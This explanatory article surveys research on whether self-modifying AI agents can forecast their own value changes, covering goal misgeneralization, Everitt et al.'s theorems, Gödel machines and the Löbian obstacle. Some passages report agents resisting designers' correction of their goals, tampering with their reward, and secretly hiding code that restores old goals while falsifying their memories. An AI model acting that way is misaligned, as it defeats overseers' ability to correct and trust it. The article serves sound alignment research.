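# Whether self-modifying agents can predict their own value changes

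## What it means to predict one's own value changes

An agent that rewrites or retrains itself may change what it wants, on purpose or by accident. Philosophers of mind and AI safety researchers ask whether such an agent could predict what it will want afterward.

Suppose an AI system draws up the nurses' shifts in a hospital, and it plans next week well but next winter badly. It has permission to retrain itself and has collected a few thousand examples of good long-range plans to train on. As far as anyone can tell, it now cares about two things, filling every shift and giving nurses the free days they ask for. Before it starts training, it asks what it will want afterward. It might still care about the same two things, or it might care much more about filled shifts and hardly at all about free days.

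A final goal, or value, is something an agent pursues for its own sake. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) contrasts final goals with intermediate goals, which an agent pursues only as means. For the scheduler, filling shifts is a final goal, and having a working printer for the rosters is a means. Self-modification is any act by which an agent changes its own program, parameters, training or character, so the scheduler's training run counts. The successor is whatever agent exists afterwards, whether or not it is the same agent as before. The scheduler is considering modifying itself by fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on a chosen set of examples.

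### Four questions

The scheduler's worry contains four questions, and people often run them together:

- Can the agent know its present values?
- Can it forecast the values of its successor?
- Would it want to keep the values it has?
- Would the successor be the same agent?

Suppose the scheduler's two concerns sit in a single line of code, with a weight on each, and the program simply maximises that line. Then it can know its present values exactly. If the upgrade swaps this program for a neural network trained on long-range plans, it may still have no idea what the network will pursue. Now turn the case round. The scheduler is a network that cannot make out its own goals, and the upgrade replaces it with the one-line program. It can read its successor's values off the page while its own stay obscure. (Oddly, it still can't say whether its values are about to change, because that takes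 both ends of the comparison.)

An agent that makes an exact copy of itself can expect the copy to have the same values, even without knowing what they are. But the law professor Salib (2024) points out in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that a goal may refer to the agent that holds it. If an agent wants to maximise the metal that it bends, its copy wants to maximise the metal that the copy bends, and the two become competitors.

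An agent can also forecast a new goal without wanting to avoid it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, describe an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward between 0 and 1 after each move. A bug in the interface lets it type a command that replaces its utility function, the formula by which it scores outcomes, with the constant 1. The agent knows that its successor will give every outcome the maximum score. If it scores the future by the function it is about to install, it will type the command. If it uses its current function, it will foresee that its successor would neglect chess, and it will not type the command. This second case is the core of the argument that rational agents keep their goals. An agent can also care very much about keeping its values but be unable to tell whether a training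 run would preserve them. Salib expects most AI systems that could improve themselves to be in that position.

Whether the successor is the same agent depends on what one takes the agent to be. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) sets out several candidates. If the scheduler is its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, then the training run ends it even if the successor wants exactly the same things. If it is its model family, the whole line of versions, then it survives even when one member's goals change completely. On either view, whether the agent survives is a separate question from whether its values do. Salib sets the question of identity aside in a footnote because his agent is concerned with whether its goals survive.

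### Written objectives and learned goals

How well the scheduler can know its present values depends on where they came from. In the one-line case, a programmer wrote them down. With a neural network, a programmer still writes an objective, a formula that scores behaviour. A training procedure then gradually adjusts the network's parameters, often billions of them, so that its behaviour scores better, but it doesn't copy the formula into the network.

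*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) calls the written formula the base objective, O_base. If the trained network itself searches for ways to achieve something, that something is its mesa-objective, O_mesa. Training looks for parameters θ whose behaviour π_θ scores well on O_base, and it doesn't score O_mesa. Two networks with different goals but the same behaviour during training therefore get the same score.

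Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, give a small example that shows how far apart the two can drift. In their grid game an agent earns a point for each apple and loses a point when a monster catches it. Shields protect the agent from monsters and earn nothing. The researchers trained one agent on games of 25 steps, during which monsters are almost always about, and then tested it on games of 200 steps. Once it had destroyed the monsters, it went on gathering shields at the expense of apples. An agent that had trained on the long games did not. Had the first agent been able to open the file with its reward function, it would have found apples and monsters there, and nothing about its taste for shields. (Shah and colleagues use "goal" in a thin sense: the behaviour has to look like competent pursuit of something, and no inner picture of the goal or feeling of desire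 need lie behind it. That sense will do for the scheduler too.)

The same gap undermines an otherwise attractive plan for self-modification, which is to give the successor one's own objective. Salib imagines an AI system whose written objective rewards making paper clips, but which training has left with a love of bending metal. It can find the written objective and copy it to its successor. But the successor may discover that casting clips is faster than bending them, earn plenty of reward, and end up valuing casting instead. To pass on the love of bending, the first system would have to locate it among its own parameters, and Salib describes learned goals as locked in a "black box".

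Language models can sometimes describe habits they acquired in fine-tuning, even though nobody trained them to report those habits. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) credits this finding to Betley and colleagues and reports that a very small add-on to a model's weights is enough to produce the effect. But in *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked twelve models about their own conduct, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back. When the models had only a description of the situation, their answers had almost no correlation with their measured behaviour (0.04). A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), calls the evidence on models' access to their own inner states mixed.

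Introspection means learning about one's own states by a route that outside observers do not have. Reading one's own source code is not introspection, since anyone with the file can do it. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) turns this definition into a test. A model M1 knows a fact by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model M2, given M1's training data and the same question, does not. Suppose M1 correctly reports that it is bad at three-digit multiplication. If its training data contain a long record of failed attempts, the report is probably not introspective, because M2 could draw the same conclusion, but it could be introspective if there is no such record.

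Binder and colleagues suggest self-simulation as one way a model might predict its own behavior. If asked whether its reply to some prompt would be an even number, the model would internally work out the reply and then check whether it is even. This method suits questions about the present but is much less useful to the scheduler, which cannot run a network that will only exist after training. The scheduler would have to combine what it knows about itself with a theory of what training does to networks like it, and an outsider could hold that theory just as well.

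### Whether, how far and which way

A forecast can be about whether values will change, how far they will move, or in which direction.

Predicting whether anything will change is usually easy, because it is safe to assume that fine-tuning will change something. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three language models on data designed to bring out no particular trait, and the models' traits still shifted. In Qwen3.5-9B, a small model with public weights, the shifts were about half as large as the typical shift in a trait when training targeted a different one. The experiments measured behaviour, which a second model scored from 0 to 100 for traits such as power-seeking or care for the user. These scores are only a rough proxy for final goals.

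Distance and direction can come apart completely. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning on data with no bias towards any target trait, while the researchers tracked how probable various animal preferences were in the model. The more probable a trait was at the start, the more it fluctuated during training, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.87 in two settings. The direction followed no consistent pattern: some traits rose, others fell, and some spiked and came back. Someone who knew only the starting levels could have said which traits were in for a rough ride, and could not have said where any of them would end up. (The researchers measured fluctuation along the way, so a trait can score high and finish where it began.)

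The scheduler needs to predict both the direction and the size of a change in its regard for free days. If it knows only that the change will be large, the nurses may get every request granted or none. A prediction that its regard will fall, with no size given, could mean a roster that nobody would notice or one that would make half the ward resign. Hunter and colleagues separated direction from size in their experiments by asking each model whether training on one trait would raise another, lower it or leave it unchanged, and measuring the actual shift on a continuous scale. An agent with many values needs a forecast for each of them. With the 24 traits in that study, training on any one trait requires 23 forecasts about the others.

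### What would count as success

Beating an outside observer is the right standard for a claim about introspection, if the observer gets a fair chance. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) describes one such test. A model writes a sentence and judges whether its "temperature", a setting that controls how random its wording is, was high or low. Other models make the same judgment from the same prompt and sentence. If the writer is no more accurate than they are, its report is not evidence of inside information.

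The models that Hunter and colleagues questioned did not meet this standard. They correctly predicted the direction of their own changes 60% of the time, compared with 64% for Claude Opus 5.5, an outside model. Claude is much stronger than they are and could read the definitions of the tests, so the models may have had some inside information, but any they had was not enough to make up for Claude's advantages.

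This standard matters less to the scheduler. If it can forecast its values with 99% accuracy, it has what it needs, even if it does so without introspection and an outside consultant can do equally well. An agent can also beat every outsider and still be a bad forecaster. After Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o to predict its own behaviour, it did so better than other models trained on the same facts, but its average accuracy was 49.4%, up from 32.6% before the training.

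A forecast should also beat the guess that nothing will change. Binder and colleagues apply a similar rule to present behaviour: if a model answers with even numbers 80% of the time, always saying "even" scores 80%, and a self-prediction that scores no higher counts as a failure. An agent whose values seldom change can nearly always be right by predicting no change, but it will miss the rare training run that does change them. If neutral training also changes traits, "no change" is too easy a baseline to beat. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* recommends comparing a model after targeted fine-tuning with the same model after neutral fine-tuning, which accounts for the changes that neutral training causes.

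How accurate a forecast must be before an agent can act on it depends on the stakes. Suppose that, by the scheduler's present values, better planning is worth 1 unit and a successor with spoiled values would do 99 units of harm. If p is the probability of spoiling, the training run is worth doing when (1 − p) × 1 is greater than p × 99, or when p is below 1 in 100. A forecaster that is right 60% of the time is no use for this decision. But if the hospital keeps the old version and can restore it in an afternoon, the harm might fall to 1 unit, and the scheduler could accept any risk below one half.

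The scheduler might first try to train itself to know itself better, but that training is also a self-modification, and the scheduler would need to forecast its effects too. Blandfort and Pawar tried something like this with four models, which they fine-tuned on records of the models' own behaviour. The models learned to make some narrow predictions, but the fine-tuning also changed their behaviour, so they were partly describing how they had behaved before it.

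The agent could instead retrain a copy of itself and watch the copy draw up rosters. This replaces a forecast with a measurement, but only for the situations included in the trial. In another experiment that Shah and colleagues describe, an agent earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, and it did very well with a partner that knew the order. The researchers then replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed the new partner just as closely, even though it could observe its own reward falling further and further below zero.

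## A utility maximiser that can rewrite its own utility function

The classic argument that rational agents keep their goals concerns the easiest case for self-prediction, an agent whose goal is a written formula. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro included among these a tendency of almost all systems to protect their utility functions from modification. An agent is more likely to reach its goal if its future versions still work towards it, so it usually has reason not to change the goal.

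Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, explain the reasoning with an example of an AI system that makes paperclips and considers making thumbtacks instead. Because it hasn't switched yet, it compares the two goals by how many paperclips each would produce, and a future spent on thumbtacks scores very badly.

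Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on AI risk, makes the same point with a human example. Someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he knows he would then kill people, and his current self doesn't want anyone killed. He doesn't care that his later self would be content. But he has to know what the pill does, because his pacifism would give him no reason to refuse a pill labelled "vitamin C".

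### Three ways to score a rewrite

Everitt and colleagues, whose chess-playing agent appeared earlier, turned Omohundro's argument into theorems. In their model, the agent chooses an action at each time step. One part of the action affects the world, and the other selects the utility function, or the whole policy, that the agent will have at the next step. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. The agent can always keep its current utility function or policy. After each action, the environment returns a percept, which is what the agent observes. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later utility count for less.

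The agent can modify itself in any way at any time, which is more power than a real system would have. Everitt and colleagues chose this assumption because an agent that refrains from harmful changes when it has unlimited power over itself will also refrain when it has fewer options.

They then define three kinds of agent. Write u_t for the agent's utility function at the present step t.

- A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have adopted by then, and expects its present policy to go on choosing its actions.
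- An ignorant agent scores every future step by u_t, and also expects its present policy to go on choosing.
- A realistic agent scores every future step by u_t, but expects each action to come from whatever policy it will have by then.

Take a machine that makes 10 paperclips in every period and whose utility function awards one point per clip. It could install a new function that awards 100 points for any period in which the machine does nothing, and no points for clips. Let γ be 0.9. A steady stream of x points per period is then worth x + 0.9x + 0.81x and so on, which adds up to 10x. (Dividing all the points by 100 puts the example on the scale of 0 to 1.)

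If the machine keeps its function, all three agents expect 10 points per period, worth 100 in total. They disagree about the rewrite.

The hedonistic agent applies the new function straight away. It counts 100 points for idling now and 100 for every idle period afterwards, worth 1,000 in total, so it rewrites itself. The ignorant agent plans to make its 10 clips now, install the new function at the same time and carry on making clips as before. It expects 10 + 0.9 × 100 = 100, the same as without the rewrite, so it is indifferent. The realistic agent also counts 10 clips now, but it expects its successor to idle forever. Rewriting would therefore give it 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 10, less than the 100 it expects otherwise, so it leaves its function alone.

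| Agent | Expected value if it keeps its function | Expected value if it rewrites | What it does | Value of the clips it really makes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 100 | 1,000 | Rewrites | 0 |
| Ignorant | 100 | 100 | Either | 100 or 10 |
| Realistic | 100 | 10 | Keeps | 100 |

Each row matches a theorem. Theorem 14 shows that a hedonistic agent acts optimally if it always installs a utility function that gives everything the top score, because it then collects the maximum of 1 at every step. Everitt and colleagues add that the result still holds if the agent correctly predicts how its successors will act. So foresight alone doesn't protect a goal. They warn that, at worst, such an agent ends up caring only about surviving to enjoy its top score and could be hard to stop.

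Theorem 15 establishes the tie in the middle row, showing that two policies have the same value for an ignorant agent if they differ only in which modification they make at some point. The agent may therefore change itself for no reason, for instance by damaging its own circuits. Judging by its present utility function doesn't prevent this if the agent doesn't realise that a changed successor will act differently. Agents designed as though their actions could never affect themselves are typically ignorant in this sense.

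Theorem 16 shows that if a realistic agent's initial policy is optimal by the realistic value function, then every policy it later installs will perform as well by the original utility function as the initial policy would have. The theorem still allows the agent to modify itself, for example by installing a faster program that behaves in the same way.

The proof is by induction on time steps. Suppose the policy at step t makes the best available choice by the original utility function, u_1. That choice includes the policy for step t + 1. If it selected a policy that would act worse than the initial one after some possible percept, the expected value would be strictly lower than if it had selected the initial policy, because the agent gives every percept a probability above zero. The choice at step t would then not be the best available, which contradicts the assumption. The policy at step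 t + 1 must therefore also choose optimally by u_1, and the same reasoning applies to every later step.

An earlier paper, Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), similarly concluded that, under some usual assumptions, agents that can modify their utility functions will not choose to do so. According to Everitt and colleagues, Hibbard established only that at least one optimal policy avoids self-modification. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because it also holds for the ignorant agent, which has one optimal policy of not modifying itself and another of wrecking itself. Theorem 16 covers every optimal policy of a realistic agent, however the agent breaks ties, but only for histories that the agent actually reaches. A successor may still be set to behave badly in situations that never come up.

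### The foresight in the assumptions

Everitt and colleagues call it nearly tautological that realistic agents perform well, since such an agent maximises its original utility and correctly predicts what its successors will do. The theorem assumes both abilities and doesn't explain how an agent could come to predict its successors correctly.

In the model, the paperclip machine installs a new utility function by specifying it, so it necessarily knows what its successor will value. But the hospital scheduler's action is "train on these few thousand examples", which doesn't specify what utility function, if any, will result. Everitt and colleagues list agents that have to learn what their modifications do as the next thing to work on. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* also states that the argument applies to an agent only if it is intelligent enough to predict that an action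 will alter its utility function.

An agent that may be unable to foresee how a change will affect its values could make only the changes it can prove harmless or, as Salib expects, decline to improve itself. Theorem 16 is therefore of limited help in deciding whether agents can predict their own value changes. It shows that agents with this foresight preserve their values, not that agents who preserve their values have it.

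The theorem also covers less than the phrase "keeps its goals" may suggest. Suppose the chess-playing agent's goal is to receive reward. A realistic version will leave that goal alone, but it may still tamper with the chess program so that the program sends full reward whatever happens on the board, and then stop playing chess.

Hibbard's paper is mostly about this second danger. He discusses Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau's "delusion box", an imaginary device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. A reward-seeking agent gets a reward of 1 at every step with the box and less without it, so it will use the box once it is confident enough that the box exists. Hibbard proposes that utility should depend on the agent's model of the world instead of its observations. He illustrates this with his dogs, which are out of sight as he writes but which he believes are resting in the kitchen.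 He cares about how they are rather than what he sees, so he has a reason to avoid delusions about them. He supports the proposal with two worked examples but offers no general proof.

Even when preservation works as intended, it creates problems for the designers. If they wrote the wrong utility function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant the function to improve as the agent learned more about what they wanted, the agent will prefer to modify itself so that it stops learning. Everitt and colleagues mention both problems, which make the agent's values easier to forecast because the agent resists correction or stops learning.

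### Agents that make small mistakes

No real agent optimises perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) show in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* that whether an almost perfect agent almost keeps its goals depends on which part of it is imperfect. They start from the model that Everitt and colleagues built and add one flaw at a time: slightly suboptimal actions, a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs about the environment or a slightly wrong discount factor. For each flaw, they ask how much value the agent could lose in the worst case from step t onward, after t steps in which it could modify itself.

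For the agent that chooses slightly badly, the worst-case loss is, up to a constant factor,

min( ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ) ),

where ε is the size of the slip it may make. The second term is the most that any agent could ever collect, so the loss grows exponentially until nothing is left to lose. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the maximum is 10. At the first step the loss is 0.01. By step 50 it can reach 1.75, and by step 67 it can reach the full 10.

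The possible loss grows over time because the agent discounts the future. When γ is 0.9, a loss at step 50 counts at the first step for only 0.9^49, or about 0.6%, of its size. A loss of 1.75 at step 50 therefore counts as about 0.01, and an agent that tolerates slips of 0.01 may install a successor that will incur it. Heavier discounting lets the loss grow faster. The possible loss doubles about every 7 steps when γ is 0.9, and about every 69 steps when γ is 0.99.

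The losses from the other flaws don't grow, however long the agent runs. If the utility function is off by at most ε, the worst-case loss is 2ε / (1 − γ), or 0.2 in the same example. With wrong beliefs it is about 1.65, far more than the careless optimiser loses at the start. An agent with a slightly wrong utility function still picks the best action by that function. It would never install a successor that scored worse on it, so it passes on its original error without adding to it.

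It would be easy to read this as good news for agents that don't know much. But the wrong beliefs in these results are beliefs about the environment, and the agent still controls its modifications perfectly. The scheduler's trouble is that it may be wrong about what a training run will do to it. It would then choose a modification that it takes to be the best and that is in fact worse, which looks more like the careless optimiser than like the misinformed one. (The paper does not model this case, so the comparison is only suggestive.)

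These are also worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues stress that not every such agent would do so badly. They assume that the agent can modify itself without limit and that no human steps in to correct it. They focus on the worst case because they want to know whether anyone could guarantee the behaviour of a powerful system, and the guarantee fails for an agent that makes small mistakes in its choices.

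### A slope of acceptable steps

An agent can also go wrong when it fully understands each change. In a 2012 essay on slippery slopes, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander makes Gandhi a more tempting offer than Yudkowsky did, a million dollars to take a pill that makes him only 1% less reluctant to commit murder. Gandhi may well accept, because he could do a great deal of good with the money and would still be very unlikely to kill anyone.

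Then the offer comes again. The Gandhi who considers it now minds murder slightly less than the one who took the first pill, and the money is as good as ever. If he accepts, the next Gandhi will find the third pill easier still. Every step is a fair bargain to the man who takes it, and at the bottom is a murderer whom the first Gandhi would have given anything not to become. (The slide need not go all the way. The danger of one more pill also rises as his reluctance wears thin, and he stops if that danger grows faster than his concern about it fades.)

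A realistic agent in Gandhi's position would predict what the 99% Gandhi will do when the second offer arrives, what the 98% Gandhi will do with the third, and so on. If it expects each later version to accept, it will refuse the first pill, because taking that one would lead to taking them all. The story looks like a counterexample to Theorem 16 because each Gandhi knows what the next pill will do and judges it by his present values, but he fails to foresee how his changed values will affect his next decision. The scheduler could make the same mistake with a series of small upgrades, each tested and approved by the version before it.

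If Gandhi refuses the first pill, he is safe, but he gives up a million dollars to avoid a change that would do almost no harm by itself. Alexander suggests that Gandhi commit in advance to stopping at, say, 95%, and set himself a heavy penalty for going further. He might leave something precious with a friend, who will destroy it if he takes a sixth pill. He can then collect five million dollars and remain almost the same person.

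The number 95 is arbitrary, and the 95% Gandhi could no doubt think of reasons for 94, so the first Gandhi has to make the commitment beforehand, while he still minds enough to make it binding. He also has to predict some of his later values, because the penalty works only if the later Gandhi still cares about the thing he would lose.

Miller and colleagues describe a two-step slide of this kind between machines. A paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance. To make it binding, each rewrites its utility function to give half its weight to paperclips and half to thumbtacks, and each expects to get more of what it originally wanted as a result. They then meet a powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks and detests paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its values. Under their new utility function, the extra thumbtacks they would gain through peace outweigh the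 loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The former paperclip maximiser has consented to both changes and now wants a universe without paperclips.

Miller and colleagues suggest a safeguard similar to Alexander's. When the paperclip maximiser makes its first change, it should also give itself a strong aversion to any later change that would be worse by its original function. But the thumbtack maximiser wanted a partner that had really changed, and it may not trust one that still judges later changes by its original function. Neither machine expected to meet the third. Even an agent that understands itself completely can lose its values because of outside events it did not predict.

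### Changing a goal because others can see it

Unlike in the cases so far, Miller and colleagues argue, an agent that foresees everything and judges by its present goal will sometimes change that goal. In their most direct example, a villain holds a gun to the agent's head and has a scanner that reads utility functions. He will shoot the agent and then destroy everything it values highly unless it adopts the function he demands, so the agent serves its present goal better by changing it.

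One objection is that the agent could get the same results by behaving as if it had the new goal while keeping the old one. Miller and colleagues reply that the behaviour that brings better results includes changing the goal, because the villain is looking at the agent's utility function and not at its behaviour. They conclude that an agent will usually want to change its goal only if it cares how other agents treat it and those agents can at least partly observe the goal.

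Blackmail is a less exotic case. Suppose a blackmailer threatens to destroy 1,000 paperclips unless the agent hands over resources worth 100. An agent that only counts paperclips will give in if it believes the threat. If it has already publicly rewritten its utility function to give surrendering to blackmail a very large negative utility, threatening it is pointless, and most blackmailers will look elsewhere. One might still carry out the threat, though. If a blackmailer is certain to turn up, the rewrite reduces the expected loss of paperclips as long as the chance of the threat being carried out is below one in ten.

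Omohundro had already allowed for cases like this. As Miller and colleagues quote him, an agent might add a term to its utility function that encourages revenge even to its own detriment, then reveal the term to deter attack. The same logic applies to bargaining. If two agents must agree on how to split $100, and one of them would find anything less than $80 unbearable, the other will probably settle for $20. If both would find less than $80 unbearable, they will fail to agree and get nothing. The oddest of their examples is a paperclip maximiser that expects to meet enemies. It visibly gives itself a horror of green paperclips, and its enemies then make green paperclips to torment it, which produces more paperclips, as its former self wanted.

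None of this contradicts Theorem 16, because Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent's percepts don't depend on its modifications. They regard this as reasonable as long as nothing outside can access the agent's internals. The assumption fails if other agents can scan the agent or read its published source code. The blackmail case shows that foresight and loyalty to a present goal don't guarantee goal preservation when other agents can see the agent's internals. Forecasting such an agent's values therefore also requires knowing about the agents around it. Miller and colleagues expect an agent far stronger than everything around it to keep its goal, and one among many close competitors to give up nearly all of its goal in favour of whatever helps it survive.

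An agent that has changed its goal in this way also has a new reason to doubt its predictions about itself. Its former self would have done even better by only pretending to change. It might have hidden a program that restores the old utility function after some time, and altered the agent's memories to conceal this. The successor doesn't want its old goal back, so Miller and colleagues expect it to spend resources searching its own code for such a trap. Its introspective record is of little use here, because its former self had a motive to falsify it.

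### Whether dropping a goal is irrational at all

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, reject the assumption, shared by everyone so far, that a rational agent makes a mistake if it gives up its goal for nothing. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The argument for goal preservation is supposed to apply to agents with almost any goal, so it can appeal only to means-rationality. Philosophers usually call this instrumental rationality, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines it in almost the same words.

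Suppose the paperclip machine works all through Monday, drops its goal at midnight and idles on Tuesday. It took the means to its goal on Monday, and by Tuesday it no longer has any goal that requires making clips. The timing problem is that the machine never has a goal and fails to take the means to it. If means-rationality requires only that an agent take the means to the goals it has at the time, then dropping a goal doesn't violate it.

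The obvious reply is that the machine still wants paperclips just before midnight. It can see that keeping the goal leads to 20 clips over the two days and dropping it leads to 10. An agent that ranks whole futures by its present goal, as the realistic agent does, will rank the second future lower. If it chooses that future anyway, it fails on Monday to do something it knows is necessary for its goal.

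Southan, Ward and Semler reply that giving up a goal differs from giving up the means to achieve it. If the machine sold all its wire on Monday night but kept its goal, it would fail at means-rationality, because on Tuesday it would still have the goal of making clips but be unable to make them. If it dropped the goal instead, no agent on Tuesday would be failing to achieve a goal it has. They accept that keeping a goal generally makes success more likely, and that an agent may rationally keep one for that reason, but they argue that rationality does not require it to. They do not predict that AI systems will discard their goals.

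Whether this answer works depends on what it means to have a goal. If it only means being disposed to pursue the goal for as long as one has it, the answer works, because the agent has no stake in what happens after midnight. But many goals seem to extend beyond the time the agent has them. Someone who wants her children to be safe next year wants them to be safe even if she has stopped caring by then. If the machine's goal is for there to be clips on Tuesday, then on Monday night it has a reason to ensure that someone makes them, and the machine itself is the obvious candidate.

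Everitt and colleagues gave their realistic agent a far-reaching goal by having its present utility function score the whole future. Theorem 16 therefore avoids the timing problem, but it applies to agents built this way, not to rational agents in general. The hospital scheduler might have the goal of ensuring that the wards have enough nurses next winter, or it might only be disposed to fill whatever shifts are in front of it. In the second case, it could predict perfectly that retraining would end its concern for free days and still have no reason to prevent it.

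In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to ask what rational agents would tend to choose if their basic desires were picked at random. He finds a bias towards choices that preserve those desires. This supports a weaker form of Omohundro's expectation. It is also compatible with the timing problem, since rational agents may tend to do something that rationality doesn't require. The bias is useful to a forecaster, but it doesn't settle what any one agent will do.

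## A program that must prove its successor will keep its goal

Theorem 16 assumes that an agent correctly predicts what its successor will do. In *Gödel Machines*, the computer scientist Schmidhuber (2003) describes a program that has to work this out for itself. It may rewrite its own code only after proving that the rewrite is better by its current utility function. Schmidhuber named the design after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a formula can refer to itself.

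### What the Gödel machine proves

The machine starts with two programs. One deals with the world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs in a formal system, which is a list of axioms with rules for deriving theorems from them. Besides ordinary arithmetic and probability theory, the axioms describe:

- the hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the machine's memory
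- the code that the machine starts with, including the proof searcher itself
- whatever the designers know about the environment, which may be no more than a set of possible probability distributions
- rewards and costs, including the cost of computing time
- the utility function u, typically the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life.

A program can contain a full description of itself. As Schmidhuber points out, some programs can print their own text.

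The searcher looks for a piece of code that would carry out a rewrite, together with a proof that running this code at some time t₁ is better than not running it. The theorem it needs has the form

u(state at t₁ if the machine switches) > u(state at t₁ if it does not switch).

The time t₁ lies slightly in the future because checking the proof takes time. If the machine finds the proof before t₁, it hands control to the new code, which can overwrite all the software, including the proof searcher.

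A machine that doesn't switch keeps searching and may find a better rewrite later, so the right-hand side of the inequality includes the value of everything it might find. This leads to Schmidhuber's main result, Theorem 4.1. If the formal system is consistent, any rewrite the machine carries out has higher utility than waiting for a different one. The left-hand side also includes every further rewrite that the new code will make. Schmidhuber gives this as his answer to readers who ask what stops the second or third change from being destructive.

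The utility function is part of the software too, so the machine can rewrite it under the same condition. But both sides of the inequality are calculated with the current u. For the paperclip machine of the previous section, keeping its function was worth 100 and switching to the function that rewards idleness was worth 10. To switch, it would have to prove that 10 is greater than 100, which it can't do if its axioms are true. It could install a function that gives the same scores and runs faster. It could also give in to the gunman with the scanner if its axioms describe him. In effect, the Gödel machine is what Everitt and colleagues call a realistic agent, except that it has to prove its forecasts.

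A machine that keeps u may still discard other parts of itself. Schmidhuber imagines a dull environment that rewards the machine for repeating one action forever, as fast as possible. There the machine may delete most of its software, including its proof searcher, because running that software would only slow it down.

The machine must also skip any improvement it can't prove is an improvement. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and Schmidhuber concedes that in some contrived environments the machine would never prove any rewrite useful. He expects modest rewrites to be easier to justify. In one of his examples, an agent with an empty fridge at 8:00 p.m. can prove that it should leave now for a shop that closes at 8:30, even if it hasn't planned the route. In another, a rewrite doubles the speed of part of the proof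 searcher. The machine needn't calculate the rewrite's exact utility, only show that the gain exceeds the small loss from making the change.

But in this second case, a faster proof searcher is worth having only if the rewrites it finds are good. Unless the machine can show this in some other way, it has to prove that its own proofs are reliable.

### Löb's theorem

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff wrote about this difficulty in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). The difficulty comes from a theorem of the logician Martin Löb.

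Let T be a formal theory with enough arithmetic to express statements about its own proofs. Write T ⊢ φ for "T proves φ", and □φ for the statement, made within T, that T proves φ. One would like T to vouch for itself by proving □φ → φ, which means "if T proves φ, then φ is true". Löb's theorem severely limits this:

If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only if T can already prove φ. For example, if φ is "0 = 1", a T that could prove this statement would also prove that 0 = 1, so a consistent T can't prove it. This is Gödel's result that such a theory can't prove its own consistency.

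The argument resembles an old paradox. Take the sentence "If this sentence is true, then pigs fly". If it is true, then pigs fly. But that is exactly what the sentence claims, so it is true, and pigs fly. Löb replaces "true" with "provable in T", which turns the paradox into a proof. Assume that T ⊢ □φ → φ, and reason inside T:

1. By Gödel's method, construct a sentence ψ that is equivalent to □ψ → φ.
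2. Suppose that T proves ψ. Then T also proves □ψ → φ. And T proves □ψ, because it can check the proof of ψ. Putting these together, T proves φ. So □ψ → □φ.
3. By assumption □φ → φ, so □ψ → φ.
4. But □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ, so T has now proved ψ. It follows that T also proves □ψ.
5. Steps 3 and 4 together give φ.

### A successor with the same axioms

Suppose the hospital scheduler is a program of this cautious kind. It reasons in the theory T, and it takes an action only after proving that the action leads to its goal G, "every shift this winter has a nurse". It is deciding whether to build a successor with the same goal, theory and rule that searches much faster. Let b stand for "the successor issues roster b".

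1. The successor issues a roster only after proving in T that the roster leads to G. The scheduler can read this off the successor's code, so T ⊢ b → □(b → G).
2. To approve the successor, the scheduler needs T ⊢ b → G for every roster b that the successor might issue.
3. To get from the first statement to the second, it needs T ⊢ □(b → G) → (b → G). In words, if T proves that the roster leads to G, then it really does.
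4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only if it already proves b → G.

So the scheduler can approve only rosters that it could have proved safe without relying on the successor's reasoning. It can't give the general approval that would make a faster successor useful. The LessWrong wiki entry *tiling agents* calls this inability to form trust the Löbian obstacle. The obstacle arises even when the successor has the same goal and is just as careful. The scheduler faces the same obstacle in trusting itself, because its actions next week will also rest on proofs in T.

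The simplest way around this is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be an ordinary theory, and let T₁ be T₀ plus axioms that whatever T₀ proves is true. Build T₂ from T₁ and T₃ from T₂ in the same way. Löb's theorem restricts what a theory can prove about its own proofs, but T₁ can contain these axioms because they are about T₀'s proofs. If the scheduler reasons in T₁ and its successor reasons in T₀, the missing step 3 is an axiom of T₁.

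| Agent | Acts on proofs in | Can approve a successor that reasons in | Can prove the consistency of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scheduler | T₃ | T₂ | T₂, T₁ and T₀ |
| First successor | T₂ | T₁ | T₁ and T₀ |
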